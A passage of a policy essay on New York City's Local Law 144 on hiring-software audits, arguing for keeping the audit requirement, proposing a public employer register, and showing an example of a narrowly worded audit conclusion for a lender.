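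The argument for keeping the audit requirement is that even poor audits give reviewers something to check. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations only because employers had published their audits, and they had no comparable evidence for employers that hadn't. Abolishing the requirement would remove that evidence without making any hiring tool fairer.

The reply holds as long as an audit gives the company no legal protection. Local Law 144 gives no immunity from discrimination claims, so a bad audit under it can mislead candidates but can't take away their right to sue. A law that treated a completed audit as a defence would be more dangerous, unless it also set limits on the results and required someone to check the auditors.

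New York could improve its own law with a public register in which every employer that uses hiring software either files an audit or states why it needs none. A false statement would then be a violation that somebody could prove. The lender can avoid overselling its audit by publishing a conclusion no wider than the work behind it:

> We read 299 refusal letters, chosen at random from the 12,000 sent this year, and found no incorrect reasons. Up to 119 letters could still contain one. We did not test whether the refusals themselves were justified.
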